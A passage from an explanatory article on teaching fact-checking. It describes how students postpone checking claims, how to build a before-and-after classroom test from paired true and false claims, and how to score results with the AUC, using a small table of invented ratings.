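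Six of the 16 postponed checking until they needed the information for their own work. This saves time on claims they never use, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the moment to check "may never come". Readers can guard against this by marking a claim as unchecked when they copy it into their notes, and removing the mark only after opening the source.

Readers can seldom check every claim. At ten minutes each, checking all 100 claims in the invented report would take nearly 17 hours, while checking the five most important would take 50 minutes. Fact-checkers have a strong reason to make the effort, because they could lose their jobs over a mistake. Students in the French study weren't graded, which may have reduced their motivation. Teachers could give marks for a short record of what students searched for, what they found and whether it changed their conclusion.

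### A test for the classroom

To find out whether a course has worked, a teacher needs true and false claims that look equally credible. One way to get them is to write each claim in two versions that differ in a single checkable detail, such as "among adults over 65" and "among all adults". Half the class gets the true version and half gets the false one, so students can't use length, tone, exact figures or footnotes to tell which is true.

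A reasonable test has twenty claims, ten true and ten false. Students can search the web and then rate each claim from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The teacher needs two sets of claims so that nobody sees the same ones before and after the course. Half the students should start with each set in case one is easier. A class that hasn't taken the course should also take both tests. Testing students on a third set a few months later would show whether the improvement lasts.

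Higham and his coauthors advise against comparing average ratings and recommend measures such as the AUC, which a teacher can calculate by pairing every true claim with every false one:

AUC = (pairs in which the true claim has the higher rating + half the ties) / all pairs

A score of 0.5 is the same as guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows invented ratings from one student for only four true and four false claims, to keep the arithmetic short. A rating of 4 or more counts as believing the claim.

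| When | Ratings of true claims | Ratings of false claims | False claims believed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 4 of 4 | 0.59 |
| After a course that teaches suspicion | 4, 3, 3, 2 | 4, 3, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.59 |
| After a course that teaches checking | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 5, 3, 2, 2 | 1 of 4 | 0.88 |

Both courses cut the number of false claims the student believes from four to one. But after the course that teaches suspicion, the student also believes only one of the four true claims, and the AUC is no higher than before.
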